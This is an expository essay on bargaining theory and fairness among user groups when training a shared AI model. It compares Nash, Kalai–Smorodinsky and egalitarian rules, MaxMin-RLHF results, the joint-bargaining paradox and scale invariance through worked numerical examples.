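At the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, A gains 6.52 and B gains 2.61, because the rule compares shares and not amounts. The egalitarian solution gives both groups the same amount. Starting from the fallback, we raise both groups' utilities at the same rate and stop at the last feasible point. The solution is

(*d*_A + ε, *d*_B + ε),

where ε is the largest number that makes this outcome feasible.

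In the example, the line of equal gains leaves the feasible set through the edge from R to Q, where B gets 4 − *a*/6 when A gets *a*. Setting *a* equal to 4 − *a*/6 gives *a* = 24/7, or about 3.43. A gets 6 from Q and nothing from R, so the mixture must choose Q with probability 4/7 and R with probability 3/7. B then also gets 24/7, from 3 × 4/7 + 4 × 3/7. This gain is 34 percent of A's best possible gain and 86 percent of B's.

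### Kalai's theorem and fixed ratios

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, characterized the proportional solutions, which keep the groups' gains in a fixed ratio. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, writes such a solution as *d* + ε*p*, where *p* lists one positive number for each group and ε is again as large as possible. If every number in *p* is 1, the result is the egalitarian solution. If A must gain two units for every one B gains, the result is Q. Equalizing gains after halving the size of B's units would also select Q, so choosing the ratio is equivalent to choosing the units.

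A proportional solution uses the same ratio of gains for every menu, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky ratio, 10 to 4 in the example, changes whenever a group's best possible outcome does.

*Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) states Roth's improved version of Kalai's theorem. The theorem assumes that the feasible set is comprehensive, meaning that if an outcome is feasible, so is any outcome that gives some groups less without taking them below the fallback. Under this assumption, a rule is proportional if and only if it satisfies five conditions.

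- Homogeneity: multiplying every group's utilities by the same number multiplies the outcome by that number.
- Strong individual rationality: every group ends up above its fallback.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Individual monotonicity, in a version that for two groups matches Kalai and Smorodinsky's.
- Continuity: a very small change in the feasible set causes only a very small change in the outcome.

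With two groups, the Nash solution satisfies all of these except individual monotonicity, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies all except independence. A solution that satisfies both individual monotonicity and independence must keep the groups' gains in a fixed ratio, which symmetry makes one to one. It must also give up scale invariance, a much stronger condition than homogeneity.

### Agreements in stages

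Kalai also considered parties that negotiate step by step. Suppose Q is still in training, so the groups first agree on a mixture of P and R. When Q is ready, they bargain again with the first agreement as their fallback.

| Rule | First agreement | After Q arrives | If they had waited for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 2) | (6.17, 2.88) | (6, 3) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (5, 2) | (6.40, 2.70) | (6.52, 2.61) |
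| Egalitarian | (2.86, 2.86) | (3.43, 3.43) | (3.43, 3.43) |

Under the Nash solution, A would want an early agreement and B would want to wait. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, their preferences would be reversed. Under the egalitarian solution, the first agreement lies on the same line as the final one, so neither group has a reason to delay it.

Rachmilevitch uses this idea to characterize the proportional solutions. The requirement is that when the parties know the fallback but not yet which options will be feasible, some interim agreement leaves all of them better off if talks break down, without changing the final outcome. Only the proportional solutions satisfy this requirement together with individual rationality, continuity, and the condition that shifting a party's zero point changes nothing. Such interim agreements are a practical advantage for groups that expect a new model every few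 months, provided they can agree on the ratio of their gains.

### Gains that nobody claims

The five conditions guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, which means that no feasible outcome is better for *every* group. Suppose the developer drops P and R, leaving only Q. Q would give A 6 and B 3, but the equal-gains outcome is (3, 3). To reach it, the developer would have to make Q worse for A, perhaps by limiting how often A's members can use it, without benefiting B.

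The problem cannot arise if the edge of the feasible set is never parallel to an axis, so that the other groups can always gain when one group accepts a loss. Carvalho calls such sets strictly comprehensive and shows that the theorem holds for them without assuming continuity. The feasible set in the original three-model example is strictly comprehensive. Han and colleagues prove that, for predictors, weak and full Pareto optimality coincide when the loss function is strictly convex.

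Applying leximin to gains instead of shares removes the waste. With only Q available, both groups' gains rise to 3, then B's stops and A's continues to 6. In *Truncated Leximin solutions*, Driesen (2016) relates the rule to Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the less advantaged.

But the repaired rule is no longer continuous. If the developer adds a model worth (0, 3.01) to a menu that contains only Q, leximin moves from (6, 3) to about (3.005, 3.005). A loses about half its gain, and B gains only about 0.005. The example also shows that leximin violates strong monotonicity, which the plain egalitarian solution satisfies.

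Step-by-step negotiation fails too, as Rachmilevitch points out. Suppose the groups have settled on Q alone, and the developer then adds models worth (7, 4) and (0, 5). Starting from (6, 3), the groups gain equally and reach (7, 4). If they had waited, they would have reached about (4.38, 4.38). A has a strong interest in settling early, because it then gets 7 instead of about 4.38.

Leximin keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives and the weaker form of individual monotonicity. *The lexicographic egalitarian solution* (1988) characterizes it by Pareto optimality, anonymity (the groups' names do not matter) and a restricted monotonicity axiom. Driesen starts from another characterization, drops Pareto optimality, and finds that the remaining axioms also allow rules that cap everyone's leximin gain at some level. With a cap of 4, A would get 4 from Q instead of 6. The case for leximin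 therefore depends a good deal on Pareto optimality.

### Equal gains, smallest gains and smallest levels

People use "egalitarian" for at least three rules. One equalizes gains over the fallback. Another makes the smallest gain as large as possible, and accepts inequality if equality would not help the group with that gain. A third makes the smallest *level* of utility as large as possible and does not use a fallback. All three select (3.43, 3.43) in the original example, but they select different outcomes when we change it.

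| Rule | Only Q available | B's fallback rises to 2.5 | A's utilities and fallback all rise by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | (3, 3) | (1.29, 3.79) | same policy |
| Largest smallest gain | anything from (3, 3) to (6, 3) | (1.29, 3.79) | same policy |
| Largest smallest level | anything from (3, 3) to (6, 3) | (3.43, 3.43) | model R |

The last column shows the most worrying problem with the third rule. Adding 5 to all of A's figures doesn't change A's preferences, but B now has the lower figure under every model, so the rule picks B's favorite and leaves A with no gain. The rule can also break individual rationality, since B would refuse the 3.43 it offers if B's fallback were 3.6.

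Han and colleagues sort machine learning methods by whether they use levels or gains. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses levels, since it minimizes the largest average error of any group. Maximin explained variance maximizes the smallest improvement over a baseline, which is a gain.

The difference matters when one group is harder to predict. Suppose the best predictor for group A would reduce its error from 2 to 1, and the best for group B would reduce its error from 10 to 9. B's error is larger in either case, so group DRO chooses B's best predictor, even if this raises A's error to 5. A rule based on gains would count A's increase from the baseline of 2 as a loss.

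### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-group idea to language models. They first analyze ordinary training with a single reward model, which in effect learns an average of the groups' preferences weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies. They prove a lower bound on how far the resulting model falls short of the best model for a given group, and this bound is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. They call this an impossibility result, but when groups want incompatible things, any shared model must fall short of the best model for at least one of them.

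Their method has two stages. When the data do not say who belongs to which group, an algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refits each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. Training then maximizes

min_*u* E[*r*_*u*] − β × (distance from the starting model),

where *r*_*u* is group *u*'s reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model towards that group's preferences.

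This rule compares reward levels, so the arbitrary constant in each group's learned rewards can change which group counts as worst off, just as it can change which policy has the largest product. Subtracting each group's expected reward under the starting model would cancel the constant, and the rule would then compare gains.

In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write movie reviews. A simulated majority of 80 percent wanted positive reviews, and the other 20 percent wanted short ones. Training on a single reward made the reviews positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short.

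The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4 simulated users with different preferences. The algorithm sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70 percent accuracy when the groups were the same size. When the first group was ten times as large, that accuracy fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing.

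The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favored the trained model over the original Tulu2-7B. It covers one of three pairs of groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Single reward, groups 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
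| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 |

A figure below 50 means that the group would have been better off with the original model. If we take that model as the fallback, single-reward training on uneven data left the smaller group worse off than the fallback in all three pairs, while MaxMin-RLHF left every group better off. But Chakraborty and colleagues gave MaxMin-RLHF equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group was 8 points in this pair and only 2 to 3 in the others. They tested on 50 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment is better evidence that unbalanced data does harm than that the max-min objective helps.

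### Worst-group training since then

*MPO* (2025) criticizes both MaxMin-RLHF and training on weighted sums as unstable and resource-intensive, because the objectives compete and training requires several reward models and reinforcement learning. It proposes a method that needs fewer resources and works on models that are already trained. The running example suggests why a max-min objective in particular might be unstable. The two groups are tied at the best point, so a tiny change in either group's reward switches the next update from A's preferences to B's.

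Zhong and colleagues extend their statistical guarantees to an egalitarian objective, using group labels supplied with the data, not inferred from it. They treat these labels as morally significant because the rule protects only labeled groups. In MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, whoever sets the number of clusters helps decide who can count as worst off.

Estimation errors are easier to control under the egalitarian solution than under the Nash solution. If no group's estimated reward is off by more than 0.1, the estimate of the smallest reward is also off by at most 0.1, however close to zero that reward is. But the cautious method of scoring each group by its lowest plausible reward can make a group look worse off only because there is less data about it. If A's reward is known to be 4 and B's is somewhere between 3 and 7, the method treats B as worse off, even though B's reward may be higher.

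Cai and colleagues list several group-robust methods from 2024 to 2026, alongside those based on Nash bargaining. Overall, they judge that these methods improve fairness and reduce dominance by one group, but that the results depend strongly on which welfare function the developer chooses. This fits the theory, since even the three rules called egalitarian can select different policies from the same rewards.

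### A group that is hard to please

The usual objection to all these rules is that one group with little to gain can limit everyone else's gains. Suppose a third group, C, gains only 0.4 from Q. The only alternative is a model, T, which is worth 1 to A, 1 to B and 0.5 to C.

| Rule | Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, with leximin | T | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, with leximin | 81% Q, 19% T | 5.03 | 2.61 | 0.42 |
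| Nash | Q | 6 | 3 | 0.4 |

Under the egalitarian rule, A gives up 5 units and B gives up 2 so that C can gain 0.1. Requiring strictly equal gains would be worse still, since everyone would gain only 0.5. Training in the style of MaxMin-RLHF would have the same result if these figures were the groups' rewards. C would have the lowest reward at every step, so only C's preferences would influence the updates.

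In the North Dakota income data, white workers, though not disadvantaged in any obvious sense, had so little to gain from a predictor based on age that equal reductions in error would leave non-white workers with at most about a tenth of their possible improvement. Maximizing the smaller reduction could give non-white workers more, but it would never reduce white workers' smaller gain to do so.

Defenders of the rule can reply that this drawback comes with a guarantee. C knows that no available policy would make the smallest gain larger, and that no benefit to A or B, however great, can outweigh a loss to the group with the smallest gain. A rule that lets A's 5 units outweigh C's 0.1 will also let C lose something that matters if the benefit to A is large enough. People who didn't know which group they would belong to might give up a lot for such protection.

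The strength of this reply depends on what the figures measure. If they measured how often an assistant gives each group dangerously wrong medical advice, the worst-served group would have a strong claim to priority, and it would be fair to ask the others to accept a less convenient model. But the figures for A, B and C measure only preferences, and C's small gain may mean that C is badly served or that C doesn't much care. The guarantee protects C equally in both cases. And if C could use T by itself without affecting the others, nobody would have to give anything up to protect C.

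## Group size, splitting and merging

The egalitarian solution's guarantee to the worst-off group protects every group on the list, whether it has a million members or one. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also treat all listed groups alike. None of the three rules uses the number of people in a group, so A and B would get the same outcomes whether A made up 99 percent of users or 1 percent. Whoever draws up the list therefore decides how much weight each person gets.

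Suppose A registers as two groups with identical preferences. The Nash solution then maximizes the square of A's gain times B's gain. On the edge from Q to P, this product is *a*²(7.5 − 0.75*a*), which is largest at *a* = 6.67. The outcome moves from Q at (6, 3) to (6.67, 2.5), which is a lottery with a one-in-six chance of P and otherwise Q. B can undo this by also registering as two groups. If only B splits, the outcome stays at Q until B registers as four groups, which moves it to (4.8, 3.2).

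The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions don't move, because the second copy of A always has the same share and the same gain as the first. (A second copy of a *model* changes none of the three solutions, since it adds nothing to the feasible set.)

Real groups rarely split into identical halves. Suppose half of A's members value Q at 8 and the other half value it at 4, so A's average for Q is still 6, while everyone in A values P at 10 and R at 0. The next table shows the outcomes when the two halves register separately. A's figure is the average over its members, and the last two rules are in their leximin versions.

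| Rule | A as one group | A as two copies | A's two halves listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (6.67, 2.5) | (6.99, 2.26) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (6.52, 2.61) | (7.04, 2.22) |
| Egalitarian | (3.43, 3.43) | (3.43, 3.43) | (4.8, 3.2) |

Everyone in A benefits, including the half that was already fairly happy with Q. Under the last two rules, one person with the hard-to-please faction's preferences would have the same effect as the whole faction, because these rules depend on the smallest share or gain and not on how many people have it.

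### Weights as exponents

The usual way to take account of size is the weighted Nash solution, which maximizes

(*u*_A − *d*_A)^*w*_A × (*u*_B − *d*_B)^*w*_B,

where *w*_A and *w*_B are the groups' weights. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used weights of this kind in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that these are the two-party solutions that remain if we keep all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. He also showed that they are exactly the solutions we get by replicating the parties and applying the ordinary Nash solution. For example, two copies of A and one of B lead to the product *a*²*b*, and its cube root has exponents of 2/3 and 1/3. Registering twice therefore has the same effect as doubling A's weight.

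Weighting the Nash solution by population share has little effect near an even split. The outcome stays at Q as long as A has between 25 and 60 percent of the population. Above 60 percent, A's share of its best possible gain equals its share of the population, so 90 percent of the population leads to (9, 0.75). If A has 99 percent, B gets 0.075, about 2 percent of its best possible gain, compared with 65 percent under the unweighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The weighted Nash solution still gives small groups some protection, because when lotteries are allowed, every group gets at least its weight as a share of its best possible gain.

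Population weights also remove the benefit of registering copies. If A splits into two identical groups, each has half the weight, and their factors in the Nash product multiply to give A's original factor. A split into factions with different preferences can still matter, but much less. Listing A's two halves separately, at half weight each, makes the pull from Q towards P about a third stronger, but the outcome stays at Q.

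Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees*, relate the weights to how parties negotiate. In each round of one of their models, a randomly chosen party makes a proposal, which passes only if all the others accept it. As in the alternating-offers model, a rejection may end the talks. As that risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution, with each party's weight equal to its chance of being the proposer. If A has a two-thirds chance of proposing and the risk is 1 percent, A proposes (6.70, 2.48) and B proposes (6.60, 2.55), on either side of the weighted Nash solution of (6.67, 2.5).

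They also consider a committee that looks for consensus but could enforce a deal by a vote. Under their axioms, the natural weights are the members' Shapley–Shubik indices. A member's index is the probability that it turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join in random order. These weights can be far from proportional to votes. If three countries have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a deal needs 51, any two of them can win, so each has a weight of one third. If there are only two countries, with 51 and 49 votes, the one with 49 has no weight.

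### Weighted versions of the other rules

The other solutions have weighted versions too. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues) defines a Kalai–Smorodinsky solution that keeps the parties' shares of their best possible gains in a fixed ratio. It also defines a solution that keeps the gains themselves in a fixed ratio, like Kalai's proportional solutions. Peitler weights the relative utilitarian rule by multiplying each party's rescaled utility by that party's weight. Giving A twice B's weight has quite different effects under these rules.

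| Rule | Equal weights | A has twice B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (6.67, 2.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (7.89, 1.58) |
| Egalitarian | (3.43, 3.43) | (6, 3) |
| Relative utilitarian | (6, 3) | (10, 0) |

The relative utilitarian rule gives A everything once A has slightly more than 65 percent of the weight. The weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a different defect, which appears when the groups hardly disagree. Suppose we replace Q with a model worth (9.9, 3.9), which gives both groups nearly all they want. If A's share must be twice B's, the outcome is about (9.95, 1.99), and B loses almost half its utility so that A can gain 0.05. The weighted Nash solution selects the new model. Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, warns that we don't fully understand the implications of weighted solutions. For population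 weights, at least, the exponents in the Nash product are much easier to defend than a fixed ratio of shares, because the exponents matter only to the extent that the groups' interests conflict.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

An unweighted Nash solution that rewards a group for splitting also penalizes groups for merging. Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose three people can divide one unit of a good if they all agree. If they bargain separately, each gets a third. If two of them merge into one party, that party gets half and each member gets a quarter. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) reports that Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues explain the loss by the members' "rights to talk". After merging, two people who could each make demands have a single voice, which helps the outsider.

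Chae and Heidhues extend the Nash solution to bargaining between coalitions in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, but their version also has the paradox. It gives each person an exponent of one divided by the size of their coalition, so every coalition has a total weight of 1. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that five solutions from more general theories of cooperation reduce to Chae and Heidhues's when only unanimous agreement produces a gain, so those five also have the paradox in that case.

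The fixes give larger coalitions more weight. Chae and Moulin (2010), in *Bargaining among groups*, derive a family of solutions in which a coalition of *c* members has bargaining power proportional to *c*^α, where α ≥ 0. At α = 0, all coalitions have equal power, and the two people in the example lose a quarter of their share by merging. They still get a third each at α = 1, and 0.4 each at α = 2. Merging therefore reduces their share if α is below 1 and increases it if α is above 1. Only weights proportional to size (α = 1) give people no reason to merge or split.

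Vidal-Puga gets a similar result from the rules of negotiation. Each coalition agrees on a proposal, and one is then drawn at random, with a probability proportional to the coalition's size. In one example, two of three people consider bargaining as a unit, but imperfect information limits what the pair could achieve alone. Under a standard rule, each of the two gets 1.135 by bargaining separately and 1.125 as a unit. Under Vidal-Puga's procedure, each gets 1.167 as a unit. The published version, Vidal-Puga (2012), reports that the paradox disappears in convex games, where a person adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one.

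Chae and Heidhues find that, even without a repair, merging can benefit the parties involved when smaller coalitions can achieve something by themselves. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, they show that it can also help two parties on the same side of separate negotiations, such as cable operators who deal with broadcasters in different markets. User groups who each negotiate with their own AI developer might therefore benefit from merging, even though they would lose by merging in a negotiation over one shared assistant.

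If members are free to leave, a large coalition may break up. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study coalitions whose members can each stay or bargain alone. Suppose three people bargain as a single party with one outsider over how to divide a good, and all four must agree. Each member gets a sixth of the good. If one leaves, that person gets a third and the other two still get a sixth each. One of those two then does better by leaving as well, and all four people end up with a quarter. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that members who respond one at a time always reach a stable arrangement without cycling. A developer who used the unweighted Nash solution and let organizations choose how to register should expect them to split into a very large number of separate parties.

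### Who counts as a party to a shared AI system

Research on training AI systems for several parties generally assumes that the list of parties is already settled. Zhong and colleagues take the parties, their weights and the admissibility of their preferences as given. Suppose we counted one half of the population in their three-response example as two parties instead of one. The Nash solution would still pick the compromise response, Y, if lotteries were unavailable. With lotteries, it would raise that half's expected reward from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody's preferences had changed.

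Countries are the most familiar kind of party, but if each country is one party, a bloc of like-minded states would prefer separate seats to a common one. In 1945, for example, the Soviet Union obtained separate seats for Ukraine and Belarus in the United Nations. A developer can limit this by using a list of countries that is hard to change, such as current UN membership, and by weighting countries by population. Bergantiños and colleagues consider the joint-bargaining paradox less relevant where members can't leave, as when countries negotiate over greenhouse gases. But a government can also change its internal rules for ratifying a deal. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, model two groups that must each ratify a deal by some supermajority. In their model, a group's total share doesn't depend on its size, but it rises with the majority that the group requires. The developer could refuse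 to recognize ratification rules that a country adopts after the talks begin. People who are a small minority in every country are harder to help, since they may have no government that speaks for them.

Someone could choose demographic categories after seeing which ones give the result they prefer. Grouping people by sex alone could produce 2 parties, while combining two sexes, five age bands and four regions could produce 40. A person can also belong to several overlapping groups. The choice of categories matters even when it is made in good faith. In the income data that Han and colleagues used, groups defined by race often had very unequal possible gains, while groups defined by sex rarely did. A developer should fix the categories before collecting preferences, preferably using those from a census, and publish what the outcome would have been under a few alternatives. Population weights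 help when categories are too fine, provided each person's weight is divided among the groups they belong to.

Grouping people by clustering their preference data avoids relying on official categories, but the developer still has to choose the number of clusters, and a coordinated campaign could create one. Under a max-min rule like that of MaxMin-RLHF, a few hundred accounts with an unusual pattern of answers might form a cluster that counts as much as any other. A minimum cluster size would make this harder, but it would also exclude small groups of real people. The developer can also choose the number of clusters by how well they predict answers not used to form the clusters, and check whether the chosen policy changes much with one more or one fewer cluster.

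Treating every individual as a party removes the need to draw boundaries between groups. But it requires far more data, because each person answers only a few questions, and it makes fake accounts the main threat, apart from false answers by real people. Identity checks can help, but how reliable they must be depends on the bargaining solution. If A and B each have 100 members, A needs more than 50 fake accounts with its own preferences to move the Nash outcome away from Q. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution, one fake account that is harder to please than A's real members can be enough.

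## Whether scale invariance avoids comparing groups

Under the Nash solution, A gets a better deal if it registers as two groups, but not if someone doubles all of its utilities. Scale invariance rules out any advantage from the doubling. To state the axiom formally, take a feasible set *S* with fallback *d*. For each group, choose a positive number *a*ᵢ and any number *b*ᵢ, and let *T* be the change of scale that turns every utility *u*ᵢ into *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ. A rule *F* is scale invariant if

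*F*(*T*(*S*), *T*(*d*)) = *T*(*F*(*S*, *d*)).

Scale invariance means that we get the same policy whether we change the scales before or after applying the rule. Rachmilevitch calls the axiom "independence of equivalent utility representations". The name reflects the reason for the axiom, which is that the old and new figures represent the same preferences and so should lead to the same choice.

Multiplying B's utilities by ten makes P worth (10, 0), Q worth (6, 30) and R worth (0, 40). The last column gives B's utility before and after the change, in B's original units.

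| Rule | Original policy | Policy after the change | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | model Q | model Q | 3, then 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 87% Q, 13% P | 87% Q, 13% P | 2.61, then 2.61 |
| Egalitarian | 57% Q, 43% R | 29% Q, 71% P | 3.43, then 0.88 |
| Plain sum | model P | model R | 0, then 4 |

When B's utilities are multiplied by ten, the egalitarian solution gives B less, because B seems to gain a lot from small improvements. Maximizing the plain sum instead gives B its favorite model, because every improvement for B counts ten times as much.

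In *Meaningful and Meaningless Solutions for Cooperative N-person Games*, Pekeč calls a statement "meaningless" if its truth depends on which acceptable scale we use. "A gains more than B from model Q" is meaningless because A's gain is 6, while B's is 3 on one scale and 30 on another. "B gets a larger share of its best possible gain than A does" is meaningful, since the shares are 75 and 60 percent on any scale. But a meaningful statement can still have no moral importance, so passing this test doesn't show that equal shares are fair.

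### The exchange rate at the Nash solution

Under the Nash solution's marginal weights at Q, two units of A's utility count as much as one of B's. Suppose we use this rate to compare their gains, dividing A's by 6 and B's by 3.

| Model | A's rescaled gain | B's rescaled gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Q now gives the groups equal gains and also has the largest total, so an egalitarian and a utilitarian who both accepted the rate would agree on it. Shapley's 1967 conference paper, *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, makes this agreement a condition on any solution, accepting an outcome only if some scaling of the individual utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. Menahem Yaari's *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981) reconsiders these theories of justice together.

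In the example, only the Nash outcome meets Shapley's condition. The egalitarian outcome equalizes gains in the original units, but its total is 6.86, less than P's 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome equalizes gains if we divide A's by 6.52 and B's by 2.61, but its total is then 2, less than Q's 2.07.

Shapley thought that bargaining makes utilities comparable because people have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want. But the exchange rate depends on more than how badly A and B want each model. If B's fallback rises to 2.5, the Nash outcome is (4.5, 3.25), with gains of 4.5 and 0.75. The rate is then six to one, even though neither group has changed its mind about any model. If two to one had been a judgment about whose satisfaction matters more, it would still apply, and equalizing gains at that rate would give (2.25, 3.63).

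The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution implies a different rate. It treats A's best possible gain of 10 as equivalent to B's best possible gain of 4, so 2.5 units of A's utility count the same as one of B's. If the developer added a model worth 20 to A and nothing to B, the rate would double to five to one, although A's preferences among P, Q and R would not change.

These rates are therefore better described as by-products of the rules than as comparisons of the groups' welfare. That is a good defense of the rules when the groups negotiate for themselves, because A can accept Q as the best it expects to get without believing that two of its units are worth one of B's. The defense is weaker when a developer imposes Q. If the developer switched to P, A would gain 4 units and B would lose 3, so the developer owes A some reason for refusing beyond the fact that a formula selects Q.

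### What the fallback contributes

Scale invariance removes so much information that it is surprising any reasonable rule satisfies it. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns individual rankings, still holds if people report cardinal utilities, such as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but nobody can compare them between people.

The reason is Arrow's version of independence, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people evaluate those two. A's utilities for Q and R are 6 and 0, but by changing the zero and unit we can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. Once we disregard the scale, we can infer only that A prefers Q to R. So cardinal utilities give us no more information than ordinal rankings when we consider only two options at a time.

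Adding the fallback as a third point preserves some of that information. An even mixture of P and Q is worth (8, 1.5). A's gain from the mixture is 4/3 of its gain from Q, and B's is 1/2, and these ratios are the same on any scale. The Nash solution multiplies them, and because 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 is less than 1, it ranks Q above the mixture. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs each party's best possible outcome to calculate shares.

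In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) consider an AI system that would make decisions for a society. They list the welfare measures it could use under different assumptions about how welfare can be compared between individuals. These measures must satisfy, among other conditions, Arrow's independence, equal treatment of individuals, and agreement with any unanimous strict preference.

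| What we can compare between people | Possible measures of welfare |
|---|---|
| nothing | none |
| sizes of gains and losses | sum |
| levels of well-being | smallest or largest utility |
| both | sum, smallest or largest utility |
| both, with a true zero | these, sums of powers, or sum of logarithms |

The sum of logarithms is the Nash rule if we measure utility from the fallback. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list it only where everyone's utilities have a true zero and the same unit, but it doesn't need the common unit. Multiplying B's utilities by ten adds log 10 to the score of every outcome, so the ranking stays the same. The Nash solution avoids the impossibility result because each group's utilities have a zero, set by the fallback, so a developer has to defend its choice of fallback to defend the result.

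A rule that used only rankings could not escape the problem this way, even with a fallback. In the published version of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, Shapley shows that bargaining theory can use cardinal utilities but not purely ordinal ones, under certain minimal requirements. Suppose two parties divide a pie and their utilities, *x* and *y*, add up to 1 at every efficient division. Replacing *x* with 2*x*/(1 + *x*) and *y* with *y*/(2 − *y*) changes neither party's ranking of the divisions, and the new utilities also add up to 1 at every efficient division. The new problem looks identical to the old one, so a rule that chose (1/2, 1/2) before must choose it again. But the division it chose before now has utilities of (2/3, 1/3), so the rule has chosen a different division. Only the two divisions that give one party everything avoid this contradiction.

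Scale invariance therefore covers only changes of zero and unit. Han and colleagues' fairness criterion stays the same if we multiply one group's prediction error by a constant. But they predict the logarithm of income. Predicting dollars instead would do more than multiply the errors by a constant, so the criterion could select a different predictor.

### When one group has more at stake

Under the Nash solution, doubling one group's gain offsets halving the other's. This equivalence comes from combining scale invariance with symmetry, not from either group's preferences. If the menu contained only P and R, these two axioms and Pareto optimality would require a coin toss whatever the groups disagreed about, because we could always rescale both groups' utilities to run from 0 to 1.

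Suppose the three models now differ in how they answer questions about medicines. A's members have conditions that make drug interactions dangerous, and they want the assistant to check every answer thoroughly. B's members find the checks tedious and want a brisker tone. P always checks, R never does, and Q checks when the user names a drug. If A finds Q as good as a 60 percent chance of P and a 40 percent chance of R, and B finds it as good as a 75 percent chance of R and a 25 percent chance of P, we can use the same utilities as before. Each bargaining solution then gives the same answer as it did in the dispute about controversial questions.

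Most people would say that A has more at stake. If we express that judgment by multiplying A's utilities by 100, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not change, so they cannot take it into account. The plain sum selects P, with a total of 1,000 against 603 for Q. But the egalitarian solution, which equalizes gains, is a poor way to help a group that has a lot to lose. It selects R more than 99 percent of the time, because even a tiny chance of Q gives A as large a gain as B can get.

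Comparing levels of well-being gives another answer. Suppose A's level is 0 under P, −400 under Q and −1,000 under R, while B's is always between 50 and 54. Maximizing the lowest level selects P. So a developer who is willing to compare the groups still has to decide whether to compare their gains or their levels, and how to use the comparison.

A developer could keep a scale-invariant rule and remove R and any other unsafe policy from the menu before the groups bargain. This is probably the best practical approach, since it is easier to agree that a risk is unacceptable than to say how many units it is worth. But the developer would still be comparing the groups, because it would be judging A's safety more important than B's preferred tone.

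The economist John Roemer has a broader objection to using bargaining theory as a theory of justice. The theory requires us to treat two disputes identically whenever they have the same feasible utilities and the same fallback utilities, even if one concerns medical risk and the other concerns style, because utilities leave out information about needs, rights and who owns what. Comparable utilities would let us say that A loses more than B, but not whether B was entitled to what it wanted. This is a serious objection to relying on any of the three solutions alone, including the egalitarian one.

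### Why theorists disagree about comparisons

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) describes a central division in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are based on the view that utilities are numbers with no meaning beyond the preferences they represent, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions are based on the view that utilities measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Rachmilevitch tries to bridge these views by finding a form of equivalence between the two sets of solutions.

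Much of the disagreement comes from using the theory for different purposes. Nash wanted to determine what a bargaining situation is worth to each participant, and the parties' own preferences and threats seemed sufficient for that. Harsanyi agreed that rational bargainers don't need interpersonal comparisons, but he thought moral judgments require them. He thought we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. On his view, a developer could use the Nash solution to predict what A and B would agree to, but would have to compare their utilities to decide what would be best.

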